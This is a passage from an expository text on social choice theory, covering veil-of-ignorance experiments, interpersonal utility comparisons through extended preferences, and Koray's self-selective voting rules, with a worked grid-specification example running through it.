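Experimenters can hide from participants which income they will get, but not who they are. University students know that they are educated, and some expect to be rich. One told the group that they were "planning to be making a hell of a lot of money". Frohlich and Oppenheimer checked whether such differences mattered by comparing Polish and North American students, who differed in their ambitions, politics and views about luck. In the standard version of the experiment, 9 of the 12 Polish groups and all 14 North American groups chose a floor. This suggests that these differences mattered little, although all the participants were students.

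Most laboratory veils also resemble Harsanyi's more than Rawls's, because participants know that chance will assign them a position and usually know the odds. Teng and colleagues mention a 2019 study in which participants wanted more redistribution when they had partial or no information about their position than when they had full information. Results like this can show whether ignorance changes people's choices, but not whether someone who doesn't know the odds ought to assign equal probabilities to each position.

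The natural uncertainty in Buchanan and Tullock's theory is easier to reproduce, because people keep their identities. Hoffer and Niederjohn (2025), in *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent*, let laboratory groups choose their own voting rules instead of limiting them to simple majority or unanimity. The experiment therefore tests how people choose rules in practice and has little bearing on what impartial people would choose.

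Frohlich and Oppenheimer make a stronger claim for their own results. They think a choice has some ethical authority if people make it impartially and widely agree on it. But Harsanyi and Rawls were describing what rational people should choose under conditions each considered fair. A Rawlsian can say that students playing for a few dollars had no reason to fear the worst position, and a utilitarian can say that they misjudged the odds. Neither reply is very satisfying if people keep choosing a floor whatever the conditions, because Harsanyi and Rawls also relied on claims about human psychology, and Rawls thought that people must be able to live with the principles they choose.

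An experiment could help the grid parties with the question Buchak leaves open. If the parties had agreed on the utilities, researchers could offer people the four specifications with a one-in-three chance of each position and see how many chose Fast, Middle or Even. This would give a rough idea of how cautious people are. The parties would still have to decide whether to adopt the typical attitude to risk or the most cautious reasonable one, as Buchak recommends.

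## Comparing one person's utility with another's behind the veil

Before anyone could run such an experiment, the parties would have to agree on what the figures in the table mean, including whether 4 for A is as good as 4 for C. The option chosen under either the utilitarian rule or maximin depends on the answer, but we can't learn anything about A from C's preferences between gambles. Supporters of the veil hope that people can compare utilities by imagining being one another.

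Few people doubt that some comparisons of well-being between people are true. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, point out that they are both better off than the average slave in ancient Rome. This compares levels of well-being, as maximin requires. The utilitarian rule requires comparing gains and losses. For example, a donor who spends $5 on a mosquito net loses less than the child who gets the net can expect to gain.

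Comparisons of well-being between people are hard to explain if a person's well-being is getting what that person prefers. Someone who thinks that well-being is pleasure can compare how much pleasure each person has. Preferences give only a separate ranking for each person, with no obvious way to put the rankings on a common scale.

### Preferences about being someone else

Greaves and Lederman illustrate the proposed solution, extended preferences, with two people in a restaurant. Makena prefers meat to fish and Laurence prefers fish to meat, but these preferences don't show whether Makena is better off with meat than Laurence is with fish. Extended preferences rank being Makena, with her tastes, and eating meat against being Laurence, with his tastes, and eating fish. Harsanyi and Arrow both used rankings of this kind, which Arrow called extended sympathy.

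Suppose an observer judges that being Laurence with fish is exactly as good as an even chance of being Makena with meat or Makena with fish. The observer also judges that being Makena with fish is exactly as good as a one-in-three chance of being Laurence with fish and a two-in-three chance of being Laurence with meat. If being Makena is worth 10 with meat and 6 with fish, then being Laurence is worth 8 with fish and 5 with meat. If the kitchen can cook only one dish for both of them, meat gives a total of 15 and a minimum of 5, while fish gives a total of 14 and a minimum of 6. The utilitarian rule therefore picks meat and maximin picks fish, but neither rule would give an answer without the observer's judgments.

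Greaves and Lederman argue that Makena can prefer being Laurence in some situation, even if she could not possibly be Laurence and knows that she is Makena. They use a story from the philosopher John Perry, who noticed in a supermarket that someone was spilling sugar, but straightened the sack in his own cart only when he realized that he was the one making the mess. Beliefs about who one is therefore differ from beliefs about what is happening in the world, and preferences can differ in the same way. People can also prefer things that they know will not happen, as when someone with an incurable illness would prefer to be well.

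If so, extended preferences don't require a veil. A veil may stop Makena from favoring herself, but her comparisons still come from what she cares about, and people with different values may make different comparisons.

### Whether everyone would make the same comparisons

Harsanyi thought that everyone would make the same comparisons if the descriptions of the options were full enough. His argument for uniform extended preferences, the fourth assumption behind his average, has these steps:

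1. Everyone's preferences have causes, such as genes, upbringing and experience.
2. The laws of psychology are the same for everyone, so the same causes would give anyone the same preferences.
3. Two people may seem to disagree about whether an adventurous life with a taste for adventure is better than a quiet life with a taste for quiet.
4. If we add the causes of these tastes to the descriptions of the two lives, nothing remains that could make the two people disagree.

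Arrow similarly suggested that if we count the ability to enjoy wine as one of a person's goods, along with the wine itself, everyone should have the same utility function.

In *A cause of preference is not an object of preference* (1993), the philosopher John Broome rejects the last step. He would rather be an academic with an academic's values than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's values, and he expects a financial adviser would prefer the opposite. Broome knows that he would care less about knowledge if he had become a financial adviser. But he does care about it, and thinking about the causes of his values doesn't free him from them.

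He explains the mistake with a formula. Suppose that your preferences between comfort c and excitement e depend on your age t:

U = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e.

With 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement, U is 1.69 at age 50 and 1.74 at age 80 (using logarithms to base 10). This does not mean that you would prefer to be 80. Dividing the formula by t/100 leaves the preferences between comfort and excitement at each age unchanged, but its value now falls from 3.38 at age 50 to 2.18 at age 80. The formula contains a separate ranking of combinations of comfort and excitement for each age, but no information about how to compare one age with another.

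A complete psychological theory would have the same limitation. It might predict what anyone with A's or C's history would prefer, but a higher utility number for A than for C would not mean that anyone would rather be A than C.

Broome finds a second argument mixed in with Harsanyi's. If I had all of C's characteristics, nothing of my own personality would remain, so being C would be exactly as good for me as it is for C. The value of being C must then be the same for everyone who imagines it. Broome accepts this, but denies that everyone's preferences must follow that value. One person's preference cannot make C's life better than A's. Rational and informed people might all prefer whichever life is in fact better, but Broome doubts that there is a fact about which is better for every pair of lives. He is sure that some comparisons between people are true, and concludes that something other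 than preferences must support them.

Broome's objection seems decisive against the argument from causes. Without that argument, Harsanyi's observers may calculate different averages, so given the same grid, one impartial observer could choose Fast and another Local.

### When extended preferences differ

Greaves and Lederman ask whether a theory of well-being could still use extended preferences if people had different ones. They think such a theory must let people decide what is best for themselves. For example, if Makena prefers meat, then meat is better for her, whatever Laurence would want in her place. Harsanyi also required his observer to respect preferences like Makena's.

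Actual people may not do this. Greaves and Lederman adapt Broome's example to Olga, who wants to be an academic, and Neil, who wants to be a banker. Olga may think so little of a banker's values that, if she had to have them, she would rather they were frustrated. She would then prefer being Neil in a university to being Neil in a bank. Greaves and Lederman see nothing irrational in this, but preferences like Olga's can lead to a contradiction. Suppose that Olga and Neil must live under one of two arrangements and have these extended preferences, from best to worst:

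- Olga: being Neil under the second, Olga under the first, Olga under the second, Neil under the first.
- Neil: being Olga under the second, Neil under the first, Neil under the second, Olga under the first.

Each person's ranking is consistent, and by their own ranking each would be better off under the first arrangement. But both prefer being Olga under the second to being Neil under the first, and being Neil under the second to being Olga under the first. If well-being respects each person's preferences about their own position and also the preferences they share, the order of well-being is circular: Olga under the first is better off than Olga under the second, who is better off than Neil under the first, who is better off than Neil under the second, who is better off than Olga under the first.

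According to Greaves and Lederman, this leaves a theory of extended preferences with three unattractive options. One is to allow preferences like Olga's, but then the theory cannot always respect people's preferences about their own lives.

It can instead require rational people to prefer whatever makes someone better off. This rules out the contradiction, because if banking is better for Neil, Olga must prefer it when she imagines being him. But if two rational people disagree about two lives, neither life can be better than the other. If even one rational person regarded education as a curse, we could not say that an educated life was better than an otherwise similar uneducated one.

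The theory can instead assume that perfectly rational people would never disagree. This makes the explanation circular, because one life is better if rational people prefer it, and people are rational if they prefer the better life. Greaves and Lederman compare this to explaining why 1 + 1 = 2 by saying that rational people believe it, when being rational includes having true beliefs about sums.

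The charge of circularity matters more to a theory of what well-being is than to a group choosing a rule. The group doesn't need to know why C is worse off under Fast than A is under Local, as long as its members agree that C is. If they disagree, they will need some way to combine their comparisons.

Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, show that this is harder than it looks. They consider methods that turn everyone's extended preferences into one ranking of lives from better to worse, and impose conditions adapted from Arrow's impossibility theorem:

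- If everyone prefers one life to another, the method ranks it as better.
- If one life is better than a second and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third.
- The method gives everyone's preferences the same kind of role.
- The ranking of two lives depends only on how people rank those two.
- The method works for a wide enough variety of preferences.

The method may leave some pairs unranked, which Arrow did not allow. Even so, the theorem gives everyone a veto, so one life cannot count as better than another if even one person prefers the other. In a country of even moderate size, almost no pairs could be ranked.

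Greaves and Lederman recommend dropping the fourth condition. (Arrow called it independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it differs from Nash's axiom of the same name.) They suggest starting from the Kemeny–Young rule, which chooses the ranking that differs from people's rankings on the fewest pairs in total. Suppose one person ranks three lives P, Q, R, another ranks them P, R, Q, and a third ranks them Q, R, P. The three don't all agree about any pair, so a method that gave everyone a veto would leave every pair unranked. The ranking P, Q, R differs from the second person's on one pair and from the third's on two, for a total of three, and every other ranking has a higher total.

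This is a sensible compromise, but it is also an aggregation rule. People who wanted comparisons in order to choose between the utilitarian rule and maximin would first have to choose a rule for aggregating their comparisons. The third person could object to Kemeny–Young just as C objected to the utilitarian rule.

Another approach derives the comparison from each person's own preferences, for example by setting everyone's worst option at 0 and best at 1. If the grid parties do this, with no agreement as the worst option, maximin becomes Gauthier's principle, because each party's score is the fraction of its possible gain that it gets. Greaves and Lederman raise a problem with doing this for a single menu. Kate may care far more than John about ice cream flavors, but on a menu of flavors this method gives them equal stakes.

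### Sympathy and the choice of whom to be

In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, the legal scholar Matthew Adler (2014) keeps extended preferences but no longer requires the observer to imagine being someone else, because some facts about a person are too basic for an observer to take on. Gandjour (2024), in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*, recounts an example in which an observer born in 1980 has to compare a life in the first century BC with one in the sixteenth century AD. Nobody born in 1980 could have had either life. Adler therefore replaces empathy with sympathy, an attitude of "care and concern", and the observer asks which life they would want for a person they cared about. He expects sympathetic observers to disagree, and derives comparisons from many of them.

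Gandjour doubts that sympathy solves the problem. If sympathetic observers always accept a person's own preferences, they rank that person's possible lives as empathetic observers would. If they may overrule those preferences for the person's own good, Adler needs a theory of when this is justified. Greaves and Lederman add that Adler's observers are really forming beliefs about who is better off, so preferences no longer explain the comparisons.

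A group choosing a rule could accept that last consequence. People often judge that a friend needs help more than a stranger without imagining themselves as either one, and a panel could make such judgments about the grid. But its members would still have to combine their judgments. Adler once recommended counting one life as at least as good as another only if everyone's extended preferences agreed, which gives everyone the veto that Greaves and Lederman warn about.

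The economist Prasanta Pattanaik raised a more technical problem in 1968. Expected utility theory lets us multiply any one person's utilities by any positive number, so almost any option could have the highest average in the calculation by Harsanyi's observer, depending on the multipliers we choose. If we make C's multiplier large enough, C becomes a dictator, because the option C prefers will always have the higher average.

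In Harsanyi's original position, the observer has a fixed and equal chance of being each person. In *Extending the Original Position* (2013), the economist Peter Hammond has the observer also choose between different chances of being each person, and these choices determine the multipliers.

Suppose an observer thinks that being A and being C would be equally bad without an agreement, and gives both positions a value of 0. Being A under Fast is worth 10. The observer finds this as good as a 50% chance of being C under Local and otherwise being C without an agreement, so being C under Local must be worth 20. C's own figure for Local is 12, so each of C's units counts for about 1.67 of A's. If B's units count the same as A's, the observer chooses Local. An observer who needed an 80% chance of being C under Local to find the two options equally good would count each of C's units as 1.04 of A's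 and choose Fast.

Hammond's method fixes both kinds of comparison for each observer, which answers Pattanaik, but observers can still disagree. Hammond imagines one person who loves cricket and another who loves baseball, and asks whether it would be worse to be the cricket lover at a baseball game or the baseball lover at a cricket match. An observer could answer by choosing between chances of being each of them, but another observer could choose differently. Hammond says he has not shown that everyone would share one scale.

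### Binmore's account of shared standards

People in the same culture often agree about who needs something more, even if reason alone does not require it. Binmore tries to explain why in a chapter of the volume edited by Fleurbaey and colleagues. Harsanyi's observers forget even their extended preferences and have to form new ones behind the veil. Binmore says that asking them to judge between A and C is like holding "a pole-vault competition without a pole". He thinks people should instead keep the extended preferences their culture has given them.

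He suggests that reasoning from behind a veil began with sharing food. A hunter who has plenty this week shares with one who has nothing, because next week their luck may be reversed. Families taught people to give weight to others' interests. Children learn the local standards of fairness by copying the adults around them, and people tend to copy those who do well. The process settles when nobody could do better behind the veil by pretending to have different extended preferences, and by then everyone compares people's utilities in the same way.

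Binmore also argues that the rule people would choose depends on whether someone can enforce it. He imagines two people, Adam and Eve, who bargain as if a coin toss will later decide which of them is which. If an outside authority will enforce the result, they can accept an arrangement that treats one of them much better than the other, and they agree to maximize a weighted sum of their utilities. Without such an authority, whoever loses the toss can ask for another. They can then agree only on arrangements that each would accept in either role, so they choose one that gives them equal weighted gains compared with having no agreement. Binmore thus reaches an egalitarian result like Rawls's without using maximin as the rule for choosing under uncertainty or assuming a duty to keep hypothetical agreements.

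Suppose that if Adam gets x units of utility, Eve can get at most 12 − x², and that both get 0 without an agreement. The Nash rule gives Adam 2 and Eve 8. Binmore's process ends with each of Adam's units counting as much as four of Eve's. With those weights, the utilitarian rule, which maximizes the weighted sum, and the egalitarian rule, which equalizes the weighted gains, also give Adam 2 and Eve 8.

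They disagree again when circumstances change faster than the weights. Suppose that a new opportunity doubles what Eve can get for any given x, and people still count each of Adam's units as four of Eve's:

| Rule | Adam | Eve |
|---|---|---|
| Largest weighted sum | 1 | 22 |
| Nash rule | 2 | 16 |
| Equal weighted gains | 2.6 | 10.4 |

If the new opportunity lasts, the weight on Adam's units will rise to eight, and all three rules will give 2 and 16.

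On Binmore's account, which rule suits the grid parties depends on whether anyone can make the loser comply. His argument favors the utilitarian rule if a regulator can enforce the specification, and equal gains if any party can reopen the talks. The point seems useful even for people who reject his story about evolution, and it fits Rawls's worry about promises that people could not keep.

The account has a serious weakness as a standard of fairness, though. Suppose that, in the original example, Adam could get 1 without any agreement. The process would then raise the weight on each of his units from 4 to about 4.7, although his needs have not changed. Standards of comparison that develop this way depend on how well each person would do without an agreement, and a society where one group had long dominated another would learn standards that suited the dominant group. Binmore accepts this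 and writes that, given enough time, evolution will "leach out all moral content" from the original position. His analysis also covers only two people who know everything about each other except what the veil hides.

### Whether the Nash rule avoids the problem

The Nash rule does not require any of these comparisons, but anyone who follows it still trades one person's gains against another's. For the grid parties, it would choose a lottery with about a 68.5% chance of Fast and a 31.5% chance of Local. At that lottery, the rule gives a small gain for C about 1.6 times the weight of an equal gain for A and 1.3 times the weight of an equal gain for B.

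The rule derives these ratios from each person's gain over the disagreement point, whatever that gain means for the person's life, so it would be unfair to call the ratios a hidden judgment about need. If C's figures were ten times larger, the ratios would be ten times smaller and the lottery would stay the same.

When people use the rule as a standard of fairness, setting the disagreement point does require a judgment about which of the parties' existing advantages should count, such as C's generators or A's control of the main switch.

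Dalrymple proposed an imaginary disagreement point in which one randomly chosen stakeholder decides if the stakeholders cannot agree. On the grid, A and B would choose Fast and C would choose Local, so disagreement would give Fast a two-thirds chance and Local one third. No other lottery or specification is at least as good for all three, so the Nash rule would return the same lottery. The disagreement point would therefore determine the outcome by counting people, and if C's district had two votes, the chance of Local would be one half. Giving each stakeholder one vote may be fair, but it is a decision about how much each party counts.

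How much the parties gain by avoiding comparisons depends on how far apart their comparisons are. Suppose they agree that having no agreement would be equally bad for everyone, and that A's units and B's are worth the same. The choices then depend on C's units as follows:

| Value of one C unit | Utilitarian | Maximin | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | Fast | Local | Middle |
| 0.25 to 1.33 | Fast | Even | Middle |
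| 1.33 to 1.45 | Fast | Middle | Middle |
| 1.45 to 6 | Local | Middle | Middle |
| Above 6 | Local | Fast | Middle |

If one party thinks C's units are worth half as much as the others' and another thinks they are worth a quarter more, the parties can use any of the three rules without settling the difference. Rough comparisons, such as that a donor loses less than a child gains, may be enough. The Nash rule has an advantage if their estimates range from 1 to 10, because the utilitarian rule and maximin would then give different parties different answers. But the parties would still need to agree on the disagreement point, and C, who owns the generators, might find that no easier than agreeing on the value of a unit.

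## What happens when parties can foresee the results of each rule

If the grid parties did agree on the value of a unit, each of them could work out what every rule would choose. The utilitarian rule picks Fast, the Nash rule Middle and the maximin rule Even. A would get 10, 6 or 4, so A wants the utilitarian rule and likes maximin least, and B agrees. C would get 1, 3 or 4 and ranks the rules the other way round. These are outcome-induced preferences, which means that they come only from the outcomes the parties expect the rules to produce. (People can also support a procedure on principle, whatever it gives them.)

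Parties with such preferences gain almost nothing by arguing about rules instead of specifications. A may argue for the greatest total benefit and C for protecting the worst-off, and both may be sincere. But each would make the same argument if purely selfish, so neither has much reason to be persuaded by the other.

### Rules for choosing rules

The parties might look for a fair way to choose the rule. If they vote, A and B will outvote C and adopt the utilitarian rule. C can foresee this and will propose choosing the rule by maximin, which would select maximin. The parties now disagree about which method to use, with A and B still on one side and C on the other.

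Koray and Slinko (2006), in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions*, give an example in which going up a level never helps. Nineteen voters rank four options:

| Voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 4 | a, c, b, d |
| 4 | b, a, c, d |
| 5 | c, a, b, d |
| 6 | d, b, a, c |

Plurality rule picks the option with the most first places, which is d. A runoff between the top two, d and c, elects c by 13 votes to 6. The Borda count gives an option 4 points for each first place, 3 for each second and so on, and the highest total wins, which is a. The Condorcet rule picks the option that beats every other option head-to-head, which is b.

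Suppose the nineteen voters now vote on which of these four rules to use. Each voter ranks the rules in the same order as the outcomes they produce, so the new table is the old one with different labels. A plurality vote therefore selects plurality, a runoff selects the runoff, and so on. The same would happen in a vote on how to hold that vote, and at every level above it.

The group cannot rely on experts to settle the choice either. According to *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025), social choice theorists disagree about which voting rule is best. A project report in KAKEN, a Japanese database of research grants, mentions two real disputes that stalled over the choice of procedure, one about a weir on the Yoshino River and the other about a road in the city of Kodaira.

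### Koray's test

In 2000 the economist Semih Koray proposed a test that might reduce the number of candidate rules. A rule is self-selective if it chooses itself when a group uses it to choose among rules. Koray and Slinko regard a rule that fails this test as inconsistent, because "it rejects itself according to its own rationale."

The test is strict because the rule must choose itself whatever the voters' rankings are and against any finite list of rivals. Ties make the test somewhat easier to pass. If two rules would pick the same option, voters don't care which one the group uses, and the rule passes if it chooses itself under at least one way of ordering the tied rules.

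*Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* gives an example in which the Borda rule rejects itself in favor of plurality. Three of five voters rank four options x, y, z, w, and the other two rank them y, z, w, x. Plurality picks x, which has three first places, while Borda picks y, with 17 points to x's 14. When the group chooses between the two rules, the three voters who prefer x to y want plurality. With only two candidates, plurality and Borda both amount to simple majority, so both pick plurality.

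Now suppose that the five rankings are:

- x, y, w, z
- x, y, z, w
- y, w, z, x
- z, y, w, x
- w, y, z, x

Plurality picks x, with two first places against one for each of the others. Borda picks y, with 16 points to x's 11. This time three voters prefer y, so Borda beats plurality whichever of the two rules is used to choose between them. A group that could change its rule before every decision would switch from Borda to plurality in the first case and back to Borda in the second.

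Koray proved that this is a general problem. He considered rules that are both neutral, meaning they ignore the options' names, and unanimous, meaning they pick any option that everybody ranks first. When there are three or more options, such a rule always selects itself only if it is dictatorial, meaning that one voter's favorite always wins. A dictatorship selects itself because the dictator never prefers another rule's choice to their own favorite.

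A neutral rule that selects itself over every single rival also selects itself against any list of them, so testing rules in pairs does not weaken the requirement. *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* uses the pairwise test because countries normally compare their voting rule with a single alternative. In 1918, for example, 66.8% of Swiss voters chose proportional representation over their existing system, and in 2011, 67.9% of British voters chose to keep first-past-the-post rather than adopt the instant runoff.

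### Why only dictatorships pass

The proof turns on independence of irrelevant alternatives, the requirement that a rule keep its choice when losing options drop off the menu. Any neutral rule that selects itself must satisfy it:

1. Suppose that a rule picks x from a large menu but would pick y if x and y were the only options.
2. Some other neutral rule picks y from the large menu.
3. Voters who compare the two rules are really comparing x with y, so they rank the rules as they rank those options.
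4. A neutral rule must treat this vote like a vote between x and y. It therefore picks the other rule, and rejects itself.

In the example with three voters on one side and two on the other, y wins under Borda when there are four options, but x wins when the only options are x and y, so Borda is vulnerable to this attack.

Very few voting rules satisfy independence. If three voters rank three options a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b, then one majority prefers a to b, another prefers b to c, and a third prefers c to a. Whichever option a rule picks from all three, if it follows the majority on every pair, we can change the result by removing one of the losers. A rule that satisfies independence must therefore sometimes let a minority win on a pair.

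Koray and Slinko follow Arrow's method to show how small that minority can become. Call a group decisive if it gets its way on any pair of options when everyone else disagrees with it. Suppose a decisive group consists of two parts, G and H, and there are voters outside it. G ranks the options a, b, c, H ranks them b, c, a, and the outsiders rank them c, a, b. G and H agree that b is better than c, so the rule must put b above c. If the rule also puts b above a, H gets its way alone. If it puts a above b, it must also put a above c, and then G gets its way alone. Either way, a smaller group is decisive, and we can repeat the argument until the group contains only one voter.

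Unanimity is needed to exclude one strange exception. A rule that always picks a particular voter's least favorite option is also self-selective.

A rule fails the test if a group using it would abandon it under even one set of rankings, so a group that uses Borda will not necessarily abandon it. Passing the test doesn't make a rule a good choice either, since dictatorship passes and is unfair. But the theorem does show that self-consistency alone cannot lead a group from "any rule at all" to a democratic one.

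### Excluding unreasonable rivals

The rival rule in the second step of the proof can be absurd, picking an option that everyone likes less than another on the menu. Koray and Slinko think a society can reasonably forbid such rules in its constitution, so they test each rule only against efficient rivals.

With three or more voters, one new kind of efficient rule passes, which they call Pareto anti-dictatorship. The group discards every option that is worse for everyone than some other option, then picks the remaining option that a particular voter likes least. The rule depends on everyone's opinion and, as they say, does not "give anybody an unfair advantage", but it gives one person an obvious disadvantage. All four grid specifications are efficient, so the rule would pick Local if the chosen voter were A or B, and Fast if it were C. That voter would end up with a utility of 1, and would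 have an incentive to lie about their ranking.

Familiar rules can still choose an efficient rival over themselves. Suppose that two voters rank five options a, b, c, d, e and a third ranks them e, b, c, d, a. Borda picks b, with 12 points to a's 11. The rival rule, dictatorship by the first voter, picks a. Two of the three voters prefer a to b, so a Borda vote between the two rules selects dictatorship. The second voter would be giving up their vote for good because the dictator agrees with them on this occasion.

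Not every restriction on the rivals helps. Koray and Bulent Unel looked at rules that use only each voter's first choice, and found that dictatorship was still the only one to pass. But in 2024 Toygar Kerman and Koray avoided this result by restricting the rivals, according to *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules*. Restricting the voters' preferences can also avoid it.

### When one option beats every other

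A strong Condorcet winner is an option that more than half of the voters prefer to each of the others. *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* proves that if the voters' rankings always produce one, the Condorcet rule is the only self-selective rule that is also unanimous, neutral and anonymous (meaning it ignores the voters' names).

The Condorcet rule survives because, whenever a rival rule picks something else, a majority prefers the Condorcet winner to the rival's choice and so prefers the Condorcet rule to the rival. In the five-voter examples, the Condorcet rule picks x in the first case and y in the second, the majority's choice each time.

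The restriction is plausible for some decisions. If people can arrange the options along a line, such as tax rates from low to high, and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favorite, the rankings are called single-peaked. With an odd number of voters, the middle voter's favorite then beats every other option. In 1999, Unel had already used single-peaked preferences to avoid Koray's result. But a group dividing a fixed sum of money can easily end up in a cycle, because any two of three people can always agree to take more from the third.

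The grid parties' preferences are single-peaked if we list the specifications in the order Fast, Middle, Even, Local. A and B both like Fast best, so the Condorcet rule picks Fast, and it picks itself when the parties use it to choose a rule. C loses the vote on the rule for the same reason it loses the vote on the specification. The rule's consistency gives C no reason to accept either result.

A majority can settle the choice of rule in other cases where everyone knows the results. *Redistribution with Needs* (2024) studies whether people could choose by simple majority from a single family of rules for redistributing income, and reports what it calls partially positive answers. As a simpler example, suppose that five people with incomes of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100 vote on what share of their income to pool and divide equally. The average is 40, so the three poorest gain from any increase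 in the share, and full pooling wins. The result is stable, but the three are voting on who gets the money, and would have voted the same way if the vote had been on the final incomes.

### When the regress runs out

The regress stops mattering if, at some level, every rule leads to the same outcome. Suzuki and Horita (2017), in *Plurality, borda count, or anti-plurality*, call this "regress convergence". Anti-plurality is the rule that picks the option the fewest voters rank last.

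In their example, ten voters rank three options a, b, c and four rank them b, c, a. Plurality and Borda pick a, but anti-plurality picks b. The group then votes on the three rules. The ten prefer plurality and Borda to anti-plurality but are indifferent between those two. Suppose that four of them rank plurality first and six rank Borda first, while the other four voters rank the rules anti-plurality, plurality, Borda. Plurality then picks Borda, and both Borda and anti-plurality pick plurality. No rule picks itself, but the group ends up with a whichever rule it uses for this vote.

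Suzuki and Horita calculated how often this happens in a very large population with three options and these three rules. If each voter is equally likely to have any ranking, at least two of the rules pick different options about 46.5% of the time, but the regress converges with a probability of 98.2%. If all possible counts of voters for each ranking are equally likely instead, the probability of convergence is 98.8%. In the remaining cases, the three rules pick three different options, and each rule picks itself at every level, as in the example with nineteen voters.

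In the basic version of this result, convergence requires only that one way of breaking ties leads to it, so different ways could lead to different outcomes. Suzuki and Horita show that the outcome is almost always unique if people judge a rule that returns a tie by the average utility of the tied options.

These numbers apply only if the group has already agreed to consider just three rules. According to the KAKEN report, basic consistency requirements become hard to satisfy when every logically possible rule is on the list. Choosing the list is itself a decision about rules, and anyone who expects to lose under all three will want a longer list. The numbers are also based on random rankings, and real voters' rankings are not random.

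Convergence can also mean that the majority wins. In a large population choosing among Fast, Middle and Even, two-thirds might have A's preferences and one-third C's. Plurality and Borda then pick Fast, while anti-plurality picks Middle because nobody ranks it last. Two of the three rules pick the majority's favorite, so the regress converges on Fast, which people like C rank last.

### Applying the test to the utilitarian, Nash and maximin rules

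Koray's theorem covers rules that use only rankings. The three rules in the grid example use utilities, and all of them select themselves. To see this, we can list the rules as if they were options, and give each the payoffs of the specification it picks:

| Rule on offer | Outcome | A | B | C | Sum | Product | Minimum | Largest concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Fast | 10 | 8 | 1 | 19 | 80 | 1 | 0.75 |
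| Nash | Middle | 6 | 6 | 3 | 15 | 108 | 3 | 0.40 |
| Maximin | Even | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 64 | 4 | 0.60 |

The utilitarian rule has the largest sum, the Nash rule the largest product and maximin the largest minimum. This follows because all three satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, so each still makes the same choice when the full menu is cut to Fast, Middle and Even. They avoid Koray's result without a dictator because they rank options by numerical scores, which cannot form a cycle as majority preferences can.

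The test therefore cannot settle the disagreement between A and C, because A can say that the utilitarian rule endorses itself and C can say the same of maximin. If they move the question up another level, they will get the same table.

The Nash rule passes only if the disagreement point does not change. Suppose a regulator will impose maximin if the parties cannot agree on a rule, which would give everyone 4. With this default, the Nash rule must select maximin over itself, because C would get less than 4 under either the utilitarian rule or the Nash rule.

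Minimax relative concession, by contrast, picks Even from the original menu but Middle when the parties choose among rules. None of the rules picks Local, so Local is no longer a possible outcome. C's claim therefore falls to 4, as it did when the engineers ruled Local out, and Middle then has the smallest figure in the last column of the table. A party who believed in Gauthier's principle and used it to choose a rule would end up with the Nash rule.

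The two-party example used for van Damme's mechanism shows the same weakness. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gave the parties (2/3, 2/3) and the Nash rule gave them (1/2, 1). If these are the only two options, party 1 can claim at most 2/3 and party 2 at most 1. Party 2 would concede a third of its claim under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, while party 1 would concede only a quarter of its claim under the Nash rule. Minimax relative concession therefore selects the Nash rule, even though it is supposed to agree with the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule when there are two parties.

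On the grid, C could restore the principle's consistency by also proposing dictatorship by C, a rule that nobody would accept. That rule picks Local, so C's claim rises back to 12 and minimax relative concession picks Even again. It seems odd that the principle's consistency depends on whether someone proposes a dictatorship.

Gauthier could reasonably reply that a claim is supposed to measure what a party could gain from cooperating, and that C could gain as much as before, whichever rules are under discussion. The parties could therefore keep measuring concessions against the original claims of 10, 8 and 12, and would still choose Even. But then they cannot treat a choice among rules as just another bargaining problem with its own menu. They also have to agree that claims should be based on the original menu, and A has a good reason to disagree.

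### How thick the veil has to be

The dispute returns because each party knows both which outcome each rule would produce and which position it will be in. A veil that completely hid either fact would end the dispute, but the grid parties may need to hide much less.

Suppose that they know the payoffs in the table but not who will be in which position. C has some chance of being in C's usual position and is otherwise equally likely to be in A's or B's. C's expected utilities are then:

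| C's chance of being in C's usual position | Utilitarian | Nash | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 6.33 | 5.00 | 4 |
| 50% | 5.00 | 4.50 | 4 |
| 65% | 3.80 | 4.05 | 4 |
| 80% | 2.60 | 3.60 | 4 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 3.00 | 4 |

C prefers the utilitarian rule if C's chance of ending up in the worst position is below 60%, the Nash rule if it is between 60% and about 67%, and maximin if it is higher. A and B prefer the utilitarian rule if they are more likely than C to end up in the better positions. All three can therefore agree on the utilitarian rule even when C is more likely than not to end up in the worst position.

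This result depends on how cautious C is. With Buchak's risk function r(p) = p², C would be indifferent between the utilitarian and Nash rules at a chance of one-third, and would prefer the Nash rule at any higher chance. As in Buchanan and Tullock's theory, caution matters less over a long series of decisions, but only if C's position varies between them.

Partial ignorance can also be temporary. The parties might adopt a rule while they know little about the grid, then run a simulation and discover which specification the rule will pick. Koray's test applies to a group that can still change its rule at that point. In a later version of their paper, Koray and Slinko note that voters can be expected to rank rules by their outcomes when they have complete information about one another's intentions. A group can therefore protect its rule by choosing it before anyone has that information and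 making it hard to change afterwards, for instance by requiring unanimity.

Parties who cannot foresee outcomes can still favor themselves if the rules may name people. The voters in Gafni's model know nothing about future proposals, but they still have a reason to take away one another's votes. Gafni notes that the strictest version of this model is closely related to Koray's test. The grid parties would have the same problem if A and B could propose a rule that ignored C, because they could want that rule without knowing anything about the specifications. A veil that hides only the specifications must therefore come with a ban on such rules.

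## Whether axioms are easier to agree on than rules

A ban on rules that name people is a form of the symmetry axiom, and all three grid parties could probably accept it. So they might first try to agree on the properties a rule should have, then look for a rule that has them. Axioms apply to every decision, so they are harder to tailor to one menu. People can also judge them one at a time. For example, C can decide whether removing a losing option should ever change the result without deciding how much anyone's utility should count. Fast and Even don't appear in the symmetry axiom, so a party that supports it does not seem to be asking for either.

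### When the axioms leave only one rule

This works until the list of axioms is long enough to single out a rule. By Nash's theorem, for example, only the Nash rule satisfies his four axioms when lotteries are available, so anyone who accepts all four must accept whatever that rule chooses. A party with outcome-induced preferences therefore has the same reason to object to the four axioms together as to the rule, once it can follow the proof. C might accept three of the axioms in good faith and then refuse whichever one came last.

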